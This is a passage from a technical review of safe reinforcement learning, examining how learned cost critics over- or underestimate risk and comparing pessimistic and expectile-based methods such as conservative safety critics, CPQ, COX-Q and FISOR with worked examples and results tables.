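The equality holds only for an optimal policy, and for the expected cost rather than the cost of each episode. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained in simulation had almost no cost under normal conditions, which suggests that practical training can stop short of the optimum. But small changes to the observations could make the policies dangerous. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Liu and colleagues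 slightly altered the car's observations, choosing the changes only to increase its estimated reward. The average reward rose from 561 to 625, and the average cost rose from 0.16 to 184. For a four-legged robot with a similar task, this attack produced nearly twice the cost of an attack designed to increase cost (121 against 66). The attack did not raise the reward of a drone that had to fly in a circle. Its reward fell from 707 to 122, and its cost rose only to 20. These tests show how closely high reward and high cost can go together, but they put the error in the policy's observations and do not measure how often a critic is wrong.

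### After a false-safe step

Once the filter has let a dangerous action through, the next decision is usually harder. Take the car from the previous section, which travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop, and suppose the critic has put the boundary at 5 metres. The filter lets the car drive on past the 10-metre mark, into positions where the critic has no data at all. At 5 metres the filter finally steps in and the fallback policy brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. An intervention half a second earlier would have been just in time. (This is arithmetic, and real systems may differ.)

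The fallback policy may also choose badly. Suppose that at 5 metres a swerve to the left would still avoid the obstacle, while a swerve to the right would hit a wall. If the training data contains neither swerve, the critic may well assign the lower risk to the right swerve. A fallback policy trained to minimise the critic's score would then swerve right.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a rule of this type in a version of their method for small problems with a known model. If the system leaves the set of states from which it can stay within its cost limit, the policy takes the action with the lowest cost value. This is sensible there because they calculate the values from the model and expect the system to leave the set mainly because of rounding errors. With a learned critic, leaving that set is a sign that nearby estimates were wrong, and the rule relies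 on those same estimates to bring the system back.

A wrong cost estimate also affects a policy that learns from a penalty instead of a filter. Wu and colleagues point out that the policy and the Lagrange multiplier are both updated using the cost estimate, so an error affects both. Suppose the limit is 10, the true cost is 14 and the estimate is 9. The policy update treats the behaviour as acceptable, and the multiplier update reduces the weight on cost because 9 is below the limit, even though the true cost is above it. If the multiplier update used the measured cost of whole episodes instead, the 14 would raise the multiplier, but the policy would still learn which actions to avoid from the faulty estimate.

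### When the critic rejects safe actions

False-unsafe errors do less harm when they are scattered. In the example with 100 actions, one wrongly accepted action was enough to cause trouble. If the critic instead wrongly rejected half of the 40 safe actions at random, about 20 would remain, and the robot would often have to take an action slightly worse than its best safe one.

When errors cluster, as they may in an unfamiliar state, the critic can reject every action. The robot then depends on the fallback policy at every step and may stall. Some filters reduce this problem by correcting their estimates during use. Stalling can endanger others, as when a car stops in moving traffic.

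Overestimated costs also limit exploration, as a method called COX-Q illustrates. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, designed it to learn from old data while limiting the cost of collecting new data. During data collection it shifts the policy's action in a promising direction. The length of the shift is

$$\eta^*=\min\big(\eta,\ (d-\hat Q_c)/s\big)$$

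where $\eta$ is the longest shift allowed, $d$ the cost limit, $\hat Q_c$ the estimated cost, and $s$ the amount by which each unit of shift raises that estimate. If the estimate is already above the limit and the shift would raise it further, the length is zero.

Suppose the limit is 10, the true cost before any shift is 8, the longest shift is 6, and each unit of shift adds 1 to the cost. With an accurate critic, the shift is 2 and the cost reaches the limit exactly. If the critic estimates 11, the shift is zero and the error is likely to stay uncorrected. If it estimates 4, the shift is 6 and the true cost rises to 14. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration rule assumes accurate cost estimates and does not effectively control the cost of data collection without them, especially early in training.

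With a penalty, false-unsafe errors push up the multiplier. Suppose the estimate stays 2 above the limit whatever the policy does, and each update adds a tenth of the excess to the multiplier. After 100 updates the multiplier has risen by 20, so the policy would give up 20 units of reward to avoid one unit of estimated cost. The policy may end up doing almost nothing while the multiplier keeps growing.

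A growing multiplier does not prove that the critic overestimates costs. *CSPO* (2026) describes rapid growth and oscillation in augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a squared penalty to the usual one. It traces them to a single parameter $\rho$ that controls both the size of the policy's correction and the growth of the multiplier. In these methods the penalty begins when the policy's cost is $\lambda/\rho$ below the limit, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. With $\rho=10$, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 moves the start of the penalty from 0.5 to 2 below the limit. An inflated multiplier would therefore make the policy stay further below the limit as well as weigh cost more heavily.

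Overestimating every cost does not necessarily make a policy safer. Gao and colleagues tested something close to this case by replacing their method's targeted corrections with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15. All three reduced reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, probably because a constant makes everything look more dangerous without helping the policy tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

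Li and colleagues also report a case of excessive caution in simulated driving. A car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway and reach its goal within 60 seconds. In 2,000 test runs, a variant of an earlier method called ORAC ran out of time 887 times and collided 97 times. COX-Q never ran out of time and collided 99 times, so the caution brought almost no gain in safety. ORAC had also caused about twice as many unsafe events as COX-Q while collecting training data (3,215 against 1,665). Both methods used the same type of critic but explored differently, so the timeouts can't be attributed to false-unsafe errors alone. Each method also had only one training run.

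### How many violations wrong estimates cause

Wu and colleagues found that methods which reuse old data underestimate costs and then break their limits, and this finding led to COX-Q. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in five navigation tasks where a simulated robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push an object without touching hazards. They trained each method ten times per task. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the policies broke the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Later, COX-Q's estimates approached the true cost and its violations fell below the limit.

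The policies were also exploring most recklessly at the start, so the timing alone would not show that the low estimates caused the violations. But Li and colleagues also compared COX-Q with a version that had no special exploration and one that explored as ORAC does. All three performed about equally well in the navigation tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is the major bottleneck and the exploration method matters less. In tasks with a speed limit, where a robot incurs a cost at every step above the limit, the exploration method clearly affected the costs incurred during training. This fits the explanation that low estimates caused the violations, because a critic learns frequent, immediate costs more easily.

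Brahmanage and Kumar's 2026 results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their method learns from a fixed dataset and gives the policy a budget, the amount of cost it may still incur. A cost critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and an action counts as safe if that estimate is within the budget. To test how much the critic's quality matters, they stopped its training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual number of steps. They describe the resulting increase in violations as slight.

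Their numbers are less reassuring. Costs above 1 are over the limit:

| Task | Cost, 20% trained | Cost, 50% | Cost, 80% | Cost, 100% | Reward, 20% | Reward, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
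| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| HopperVelocity | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

"Minor" fairly describes three of the six tasks and perhaps HopperVelocity, which ended just over the limit. In the two circle tasks, the cost was about five times as high with the 20%-trained critic as with the fully trained one. The average cost over all six tasks was 1.40 with the 20%-trained critic and 0.55 with the fully trained one. Reward was also higher with the less trained critic in five of the six tasks, as one would expect if the policy was gaining reward from unsafe actions that the critic had wrongly accepted. The costs do not always fall as training continues, so they are probably fairly noisy.

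The early-stopped critics may well have underestimated costs too, because bootstrapping takes time to carry later costs back to earlier steps. If the estimates start at zero, costs accrue steadily and the network fits each target immediately, then with the reported settings the estimates of a critic stopped at 20% would have reached about 63% of the true cost. At 80% they would have reached 98%, so slow bootstrapping can't easily explain why CarCircle1 was still well over the limit at that stage.

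Even so, performance held up well on four of the six tasks with a poor critic, and the method's design helps explain why. Brahmanage and Kumar train the critic only on recorded actions and the policy to imitate the better ones. An undertrained critic can be wrong about these actions, but the policy has little chance to search for unfamiliar ones whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic also learns separately from the policy, whereas in COX-Q the critic and policy keep changing in response to each other.

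The budget provides a further correction, because during use the method subtracts actual costs from it and spreads the rest over the remaining steps. Suppose a robot may incur a cost of 20 over 100 steps, but low estimates lead it to incur 15 in the first 50. Only 5 is left for the other 50 steps, so its allowance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per step and the critic accepts fewer actions. This works for costs that build up gradually, such as time spent above a speed limit, but not when the first wrongly accepted action causes a crash.

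## Training the critic to rate unfamiliar actions as dangerous

When a critic overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions, it does less damage than when it underestimates the risk, because the policy learns to avoid actions the critic rates as dangerous. Pessimistic training therefore adds a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimated risk of actions the data does not support. Methods differ in which actions they penalise and whether the penalty extends to unfamiliar states.

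### Penalising whatever the policy proposes

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, started from conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers reward estimates for actions missing from a dataset. They reversed the sign so that it raises risk estimates instead. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

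where $D$ is the recorded data, $\pi$ the current policy, $y$ the usual bootstrapped target and $\alpha$ the strength of the pessimism. The term with the minus sign raises the estimates for actions the policy would now take in recorded states. The next term lowers the estimates for the actions that were really taken there. If the policy behaves exactly as the data does, the two cancel.

In the earlier braking example, no driver in the data braked gently at 12 metres, and the critic's estimate of 0.02 for that action fed into the target for coasting at 30 metres. With the new loss, nothing keeps the estimate for gentle braking low, so it can rise to 1, the cap set by Bharadhwaj and colleagues. The target for coasting becomes $0.7\times1=0.7$ instead of 0.014. The true score is 0.49, so the critic now overestimates the danger instead of underestimating it. Once the policy learns to brake hard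 at 12 metres, the target for coasting falls again.

The picture is less reassuring when the data contains all the actions in different proportions. If the critic could set each estimate separately, the minimum of the loss would be at

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose the data contains actions A and B equally often, the policy now chooses A 90% of the time, and $\alpha=0.5$, the value used in the experiments. The estimate for A rises by $0.5\times(1.8-1)=0.4$, and the estimate for B *falls* by 0.4. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, the average shift is $+0.32$, so the critic is pessimistic on average. But if B has a true risk of 0.3, its estimate is now $-0.1$, and any filter with a positive limit accepts it.

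This matters because the robot draws actions from the policy until one has an estimate below a limit, up to 100 times. It then takes the draw with the lowest estimate, even if none is below the limit. In the example, it would almost certainly draw B and choose it. The effect is probably milder in practice, because a real network ties the estimates of similar actions together and new data keeps changing the proportions.

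The limit changes during training. It is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the tolerated failure probability per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and $\hat V=0.01$, the limit is 0.0002. If $\hat V$ is 0.05, the limit is negative, so no ordinary risk estimate can fall below it, and the robot takes the lowest-scoring action it has drawn.

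Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to learn to walk. The critic learned only from a yes-or-no failure signal. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier safe exploration methods, and rewards were similar or better. Two of the other methods, one of which used an ensemble of 20 safety critics, also reached almost zero failures, but the conservative critic reached that level much sooner.

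The method did not prevent all failures. Even with $\chi=0$, quite a few occurred early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors before it had learned much. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Performance was nearly the same with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. That is odd if the overestimate is what keeps the robot safe, because the overestimate is proportional to $\alpha$ in the formula above. Perhaps the cap at 1 or the small policy updates matter more than the exact size of the penalty.

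### What the failure bound requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved a bound on the failure probability of each updated policy. With high probability,

$$P_{\text{fail}}\;\le\;\chi-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\zeta+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The tolerated failure probability is $\chi$. The sampling error $\zeta$ arises because the method measures the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and it shrinks as that number grows. The other two terms use the advantage of an action, which is how much riskier the action is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage, and it lowers the bound. The last term raises the bound to account for the change in policy, and it grows with $\delta$ and $\epsilon_C$. $\delta$ is a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence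 between the old and new policies, which measures how far apart they are. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

The experiments used $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. If $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.01}{0.01^2}\approx14$$

A probability is never above 1, so a bound of 14 doesn't constrain it. The average overestimate $\Delta$ would have to be about 0.14 to cancel the term, because the bound divides $\Delta$ by 0.01.

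The filter makes this hard to achieve. The proof assumes that every executed action stays within the limit, so the estimated advantage is at most 0.0003 when $\chi=0.03$. If the true average advantage is at least $-0.01$, as $\epsilon_C=0.01$ implies, the overestimate is at most 0.0103. An overestimate of that size lowers the 14 by about 1. The bound could be useful at these settings only if $\epsilon_C$ were below roughly 0.0008.

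Since $\epsilon_C$ depends on the new policy, it cannot be calculated before the update, so the proof uses its upper bound of 2. The last term is then about 2,800, and to cancel it the critic would have to overestimate by 28 on average, even though its output never exceeds 1. The term is this large mainly because the horizon is long. With $\gamma=0.7$, the default used by Srinivasan and colleagues, and $\epsilon_C=0.01$, it is only 0.011, but a failure ten steps ahead then has about 3% of the weight of an immediate one.

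Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that if a critic heavily overestimates danger, it will reject every action and halt the robot, so they stop after drawing 100 actions. They concede that taking the lowest-scoring action at that point breaks the guarantee early in training.

Even a large enough $\Delta$ would not guarantee the robot's protection in any particular state, because $\Delta$ is an average. If the critic overestimates by 0.2 in 90 of 100 states and underestimates by 0.4 in the other ten, the average is still the required 0.14. The average also covers only states that the old policy visited, so it gives no information about the critic's estimates in states that the new policy is the first to reach.

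### Penalising only unfamiliar actions

Xu and colleagues rejected this kind of pessimism for learning from a fixed dataset, arguing that it raises the estimated cost of every action the policy proposes, including familiar actions whose cost is already in the data. Their method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning, tests whether a proposed action is familiar and penalises it only if it is not.

The test uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the recorded states and actions. The encoder maps each action and its state to a normal distribution over codes, and the decoder reconstructs the action from a code. Training also pulls these distributions towards the standard normal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An action counts as OOD if the KL divergence of its distribution from the standard normal exceeds a threshold $d$. For example, suppose the code is a single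 number and $d = 1$. An action whose distribution has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.14, so it isn't flagged. With mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the divergence is about 4.5 and the action is flagged.

During training, the method draws several actions from the policy in each recorded state and collects those that fail the test. The cost critic $Q_c$ then minimises

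$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the bootstrapped cost target and $\nu$ stands for the flagged actions. Training adjusts $\alpha$ until their estimated cost reaches 1.5 times the cost limit $l$. In the experiments the limit was 30, so the target for flagged actions was 45.

Xu and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of this cost from the reward, as Lagrangian methods do, did not work well. They call the cost critic "distorted" because its estimates for flagged actions are too high, and the excess spreads to familiar actions near the edge of the data. Suppose one of these familiar actions has a true cost of 20 and an estimated cost of 28. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty for that action would be 8 units of reward too large. A check against the limit of 30 would still correctly accept the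 action, because both the true and estimated costs are below the limit.

They therefore use the cost critic only for this yes-or-no check, in the target for the reward critic $Q_r$:

$$y_r=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\;Q_r(s',a')\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the estimated cost of the next action is within the limit and 0 otherwise. If a step earns a reward of 1 and leads to an action worth 80, the target is normally $1+0.99\times80=80.2$. If the next action's estimated cost is 45, which is over the limit, the target is 1. The policy update applies the same indicator. The method relies on rewards never being negative, as Xu and colleagues assume, because a value of zero would look attractive if other actions had negative values.

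The tests used three simulated walking and running robots whose motors had to stay below a total torque limit. Half of the two million recorded steps came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. The method earned more reward than two combinations of earlier techniques while staying within the limit. Its total torque was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder had wrongly flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar.

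The opposite mistake, failing to flag an unfamiliar action, is more dangerous, and nothing in the training rules it out. The encoder is a neural network that was not trained on the unfamiliar action, so it may give that action an ordinary-looking code. The proof that flagged actions end up above the limit also doesn't cover actions that are completely absent from the data. The size of the increase depends on dividing by each action's probability in the data, so that probability must be above zero, however small. Xu and colleagues also leave out unfamiliar states, since they train the critic only on states from the dataset.

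### Extending the penalty to unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, apply pessimism to a safety margin instead of a risk. A control barrier function $B(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and its filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\dot B(s,a)+\kappa B(s)\ge0$$

Here $\dot B$ is the margin's rate of change under action $a$, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa=0.5$, a margin of 2 may fall by at most 1 per second, and a margin of 0.2 by at most 0.1. The filter replaces a rejected action with the closest one that satisfies the condition, so it often changes the policy's action only slightly.

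For each safe state in the data, Tabbara and Sibai draw random actions $v$, predict the next state $s'_v$ with a learned model of the dynamics, and add a term to the loss that lowers the margins of these predicted states:

$$\tau\ln\sum_{v}\exp\!\left(\frac{B(s'_v)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is a soft maximum, which stays close to the highest margin in the group when $\tau$ is small. For margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 with $\tau=0.5$, the soft maximum is 2.04, and about 93% of the downward push falls on the state with margin 2. The penalty therefore mainly lowers the margin of the state that looks safest. Other terms in the loss push that margin back up if the state is in the data and labelled safe, but little counteracts the penalty if the state is unfamiliar. However, the method relies on the dynamics model to predict where unfamiliar actions lead, and that model has the same gaps in its data.

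In a simulated test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle, using only images from above. Without a filter, two policies trained by imitating the data collided in 29% of runs and reached the goal in 95%. With an ordinary barrier function as the filter, they collided in 11% and reached the goal in 73%. With the conservative one, they had no collisions in 100 runs and reached the goal in 90%, so it was both safer and less obstructive than the ordinary one. A third, hand-written controller did worse with both filters and still collided in 4% of runs with the conservative one. When the agent received its exact position instead of images, neither filter allowed any collisions, so the conservative one had no safety advantage.

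On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, the conservative filter reduced the average cost over five policies from 1.49 to 0.59, where anything below 1 is within the limit. The ordinary barrier function raised it to 2.34. On a hopping robot, the conservative filter reduced the cost from 0.74 to 0.31, and the ordinary barrier function reduced it to 0.39. The conservative filter hardly changed the average reward. One of the five policies still exceeded the limit on both robots.

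An earlier, cruder pessimistic method failed in the same tests. It labels a state as unsafe if the recorded behaviour would have been unlikely to lead there. In the navigation task with exact positions, agents using it reached the goal in only 6% of runs on average. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the recorded paths lay close together, so many of the states labelled unsafe overlapped with safe ones. Their own method has no formal guarantee, and they have not tested it on physical robots. Conservative losses can also do worse than an ordinary latent filter, as they did in a test described in a later section.

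In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate both the state and the action in each unfamiliar pair. They first give every recorded step a danger score, which is the highest cost in the steps that follow, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. If a failure costs 1, a score above 0.5 means a failure follows within about 14 steps. An autoencoder then learns to produce states and actions for a given danger score and remaining cost budget, and a classifier picks out the generated pairs that look unsafe. To obtain out-of-distribution pairs, they give the autoencoder scores and budgets slightly outside the range in the data and keep the pairs that it reconstructs badly.

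Training raises the estimated cost of the unsafe and OOD pairs above a threshold and lowers their estimated reward. The lower reward is meant to keep the policy from choosing a dangerous action whose reward would otherwise outweigh its high estimated cost. But some of the generated pairs may be physically impossible, and penalising those would teach the critic little about the unfamiliar states a robot can reach.

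The danger threshold determines how much reward the policy gives up. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and the cost limit was again 1. Looking one step ahead gave a reward of 0.97 and a cost of 4.50, while looking 14 steps ahead gave a reward of 0.86 and a cost of 0.46. At 24 steps, the cost fell only to 0.13, but the reward dropped to 0.31. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the strictest setting brought both cost and reward to zero.

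Tao and colleagues also trained on as little as a quarter of the data for a driving simulator. Their policies stayed within the cost limit, while a policy that imitated only the safe recordings exceeded it. This supports the method as a whole, but the test does not separate the effect of the penalty on OOD pairs from the effect of the extra training data the autoencoder supplies.

### Blocked actions and flat gradients

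The usual complaint about pessimistic critics is that they block safe actions. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou et al., 2025) adds that pessimism can stop the policy from learning. Many policies improve by following the critic's gradient, which gives the direction to adjust an action to reduce its estimated danger fastest. If a critic rates nearly every action as equally dangerous, the gradient is almost zero and gives the policy almost no information about how to make its actions safer.

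Adding the same amount to every estimate preserves the differences between actions, but those differences can change when estimates reach a ceiling or when the increase varies across inputs. If two actions have true risks of 0.05 and 0.6 and pessimism raises both estimates to a cap of 1, the critic no longer distinguishes them.

Bethell and colleagues propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which applies more pessimism where the critic has less data. For each recorded state and action they calculate

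$$u=g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}g$$

where $g$ describes how the critic's output at that point would change with each of its parameters, the $g_i$ describe the same for all the examples in the training batch, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. The result is high if the output depends on parameters that the other examples barely constrain. With a single parameter, $g=2$ and a sum of 100 over the batch, $u=4/100=0.04$. If the sum is only 5, $u=0.8$. The pessimistic term is weighted by $\ln(1+u)$, which is doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. An uncertain, costly example could thus get a weight of 1.18, and a well-supported, cheap one a weight of 0.04.

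The loss formula does not match this description. Minimising it as printed would lower the estimated cost of alternative actions and raise that of the recorded ones, which is the opposite of pessimism. Either the formula or the explanation must be wrong.

A further step pulls the critic's most uncertain estimates towards a weighted average of the costs of similar examples, with closer ones counting more. If a neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and one at distance 3 has a cost of 0.2, the new target is $0.75\times0+0.25\times0.2=0.05$. This reduces needless caution in sparsely covered regions. But it can also reintroduce the error that pessimism is meant to prevent, because the estimate for a dangerous state surrounded by safe examples would be pulled down towards their low costs. Limiting how far each update can move the critic reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

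In a simulated task where a car had to reach a goal among 20 hazards, Bethell and colleagues compared the gradients of three critics with the true gradients. The mean squared error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which supports the complaint about gradients. The 83% reduction that Bethell and colleagues report is relative to the ordinary critic. But the conservative critic was the best of the three at separating hazardous areas from safe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new method.

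They also report about 40% fewer safety violations. The result closest to that figure comes from a task where the car had to press the correct button. The average cost during training was 9.50 for a learner with no safety mechanism and 6.02 for theirs. The conservative critic had a lower cost, 5.57, but also less reward (5.48 against 6.38).

After training, they ran each policy ten times:

| Task | Cost budget | Cost, ordinary critic | Cost, conservative | Cost, uncertain | Success, ordinary | Success, conservative | Success, uncertain |
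|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 0.2 | – | – | – |

The new critic's policies completed every run in the five tasks that have a success rate, but they exceeded the cost budget in four of the six tasks. In CarGoal2 and both button tasks, their costs were about three to four times the budget. Costs also varied widely between runs. In CarButton1 the standard deviation was 28.4 around a mean of 15.9, so ten runs can't show whether the conservative critic was safer there.

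The ordinary critic's policies stalled most, with no successes in CarButton2, while the conservative critic's policies succeeded in 80% of runs. These results do not fit the idea that stalling comes from pessimism. An ordinary critic can evidently become too cautious without a pessimistic term, perhaps because experience fails to correct its false-unsafe errors.

### How the older methods rank

The conservative critic from 2020 had middling results in these tests by Bethell and colleagues, revised in February 2026. Its policies stayed within the cost budget in only one of six tasks, compared with three for the ordinary critic. Two of those three were button tasks, where the ordinary critic's policies mostly failed to reach the button.

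Constraints Penalized Q-learning does worse against newer methods. Tao and colleagues compared it with others on nine tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for learning safe policies offline. Among the methods was FISOR, which avoids asking about unfamiliar actions by using expectile learning, a technique that the next section explains. A cost below 1 is within the limit:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
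|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning | 0.16 | 2.70 | 5 of 9 |
| Imitation of safe recordings | 0.56 | 0.81 | 7 of 9 |
| FISOR | 0.48 | 0.25 | 8 of 9 |
| Feasibility-aware pessimism | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9 of 9 |

One task, a hopping robot with a speed limit, accounts for much of the older method's average cost. Without that task, the average would be 1.13, still over the cost limit. In several of the tasks where the method was safe, it also achieved very little. For example, its cost and reward were both zero on a task where a four-legged robot was supposed to run in a circle.

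Tao and colleagues designed the method that won their comparison, as Bethell and colleagues did in theirs, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. That bias can't easily explain why Constraints Penalized Q-learning also did worse than plain imitation of the safe recordings, which uses no critic and earned more than three times the reward at less than a third of the cost.

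## Learning from recorded actions and staying close to the data

Pessimistic training still evaluates unfamiliar actions, because it has to find them before it can penalise them. One way to avoid these evaluations is to train the critic only on actions in the data. The other is to keep the system in situations the data covers, so that the critic rarely has to evaluate an unfamiliar one.

### Estimating the safest recorded action

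The earlier braking example went wrong because the target for a recorded action used the estimate for an unrecorded one. A better target would use the lowest score among the actions recorded in the next state. But a robot with continuous movements almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the data usually contain only one action per state, with no others to compare.

Expectile regression gets around this with a second network, $V(s)$, which receives only the state. A network gives similar states similar outputs, so $V$ in effect pools the actions recorded in similar states. For a critic whose high scores mean danger, training minimises

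$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)<V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s)\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average score. As $\tau$ approaches 1, scores below $V$ get more weight, and $V$ moves towards the lowest score. Suppose the data contain three actions equally often, with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Then $V$ is 0.4 for $\tau=0.5$, 0.18 for $\tau=0.9$ and 0.11 for $\tau=0.99$. $V(s')$ replaces $Q(s',a')$ in the critic's target, so the calculation uses no unrecorded actions.

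In the braking example, every driver braked hard at 12 metres and stopped in time. $V$ is therefore close to 0 there, and so is the target for coasting at 30 metres. That target is correct as long as the car brakes hard at 12 metres. If the policy proposes gentle braking there instead, the filter has to reject it, which requires the critic's estimate for an action that no driver took. Expectile regression keeps such estimates out of the training targets, but the filter still relies on them.

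### When no recorded action is safe

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used expectile regression to identify dead ends, states from which no policy can avoid failure. In a deterministic environment, an exact critic that assumes the best future actions outputs 0 for every state from which failure can be avoided. If failure always follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end, every dead end scores at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, which is 0.24 for $\gamma=0.7$ and $H=5$. A limit between 0 and 0.24 would then separate the two kinds of state.

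An expectile blurs this gap when the safe action is rare in the data. Suppose 19 of 20 recorded actions in a state lead straight to failure, which scores 1 in their version, and the other is safe and scores 0. With $\tau=0.9$, $V$ is 0.68, so the state looks like a dead end although the data contain an escape. Raising $\tau$ helps but has its own drawback, as V-OCBF's results show below.

The critic in this method learns only from recorded actions, but the fallback policy may take unrecorded ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that where every recorded action is dangerous, an unrecorded action that might be safe is the better choice. If the recorded actions fail 95% of the time and one unrecorded action in five works, trying an unrecorded one lowers the failure rate to 80%. When they restricted the fallback policy to recorded actions, the result was unsafe, and they attribute this to states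 where the data contained no safe action.

The argument does not apply where the data contain a safe action, but the fallback policy's training does not distinguish these cases from those where the data contain none. The policy moves towards whichever action has the lowest estimated risk, so it can abandon a recorded safe action for an unrecorded one that only looks safer.

In the simulated tests, any contact with a hazard ended the episode. On one navigation task, an ordinary learner had 12,375 violations during training, Recovery RL had 408 and the new method had 236. The new method also earned an average reward of 14.1, against 1.2 for Recovery RL, because it intervened less often. On the hardest task, with a four-legged robot, the new method had more violations than Recovery RL during training (706 against 546) but fewer afterwards (in 5% of test episodes against 22%).

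### Building the policy from recorded actions

FISOR, the method of Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, applies the same restriction to the policy as to the critic. It learns a safety value function by expectile regression, with the sign reversed: $V_h(s)\le0$ means that failure is still avoidable. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

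$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a)\le0\} & \text{if } V_h(s)\le0\\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

Here $A_r$ is the action's advantage in reward, $A_h$ is its advantage in danger, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly each advantage counts. In a safe state, the policy excludes recorded actions that lead out of the safe region and favours the most rewarding of the rest. In an unsafe state, it ignores reward and favours the actions that keep the violation smallest. When Zheng and colleagues removed the rule for unsafe states, the cost on one car task rose from 0.33 times the limit to 5.46 times.

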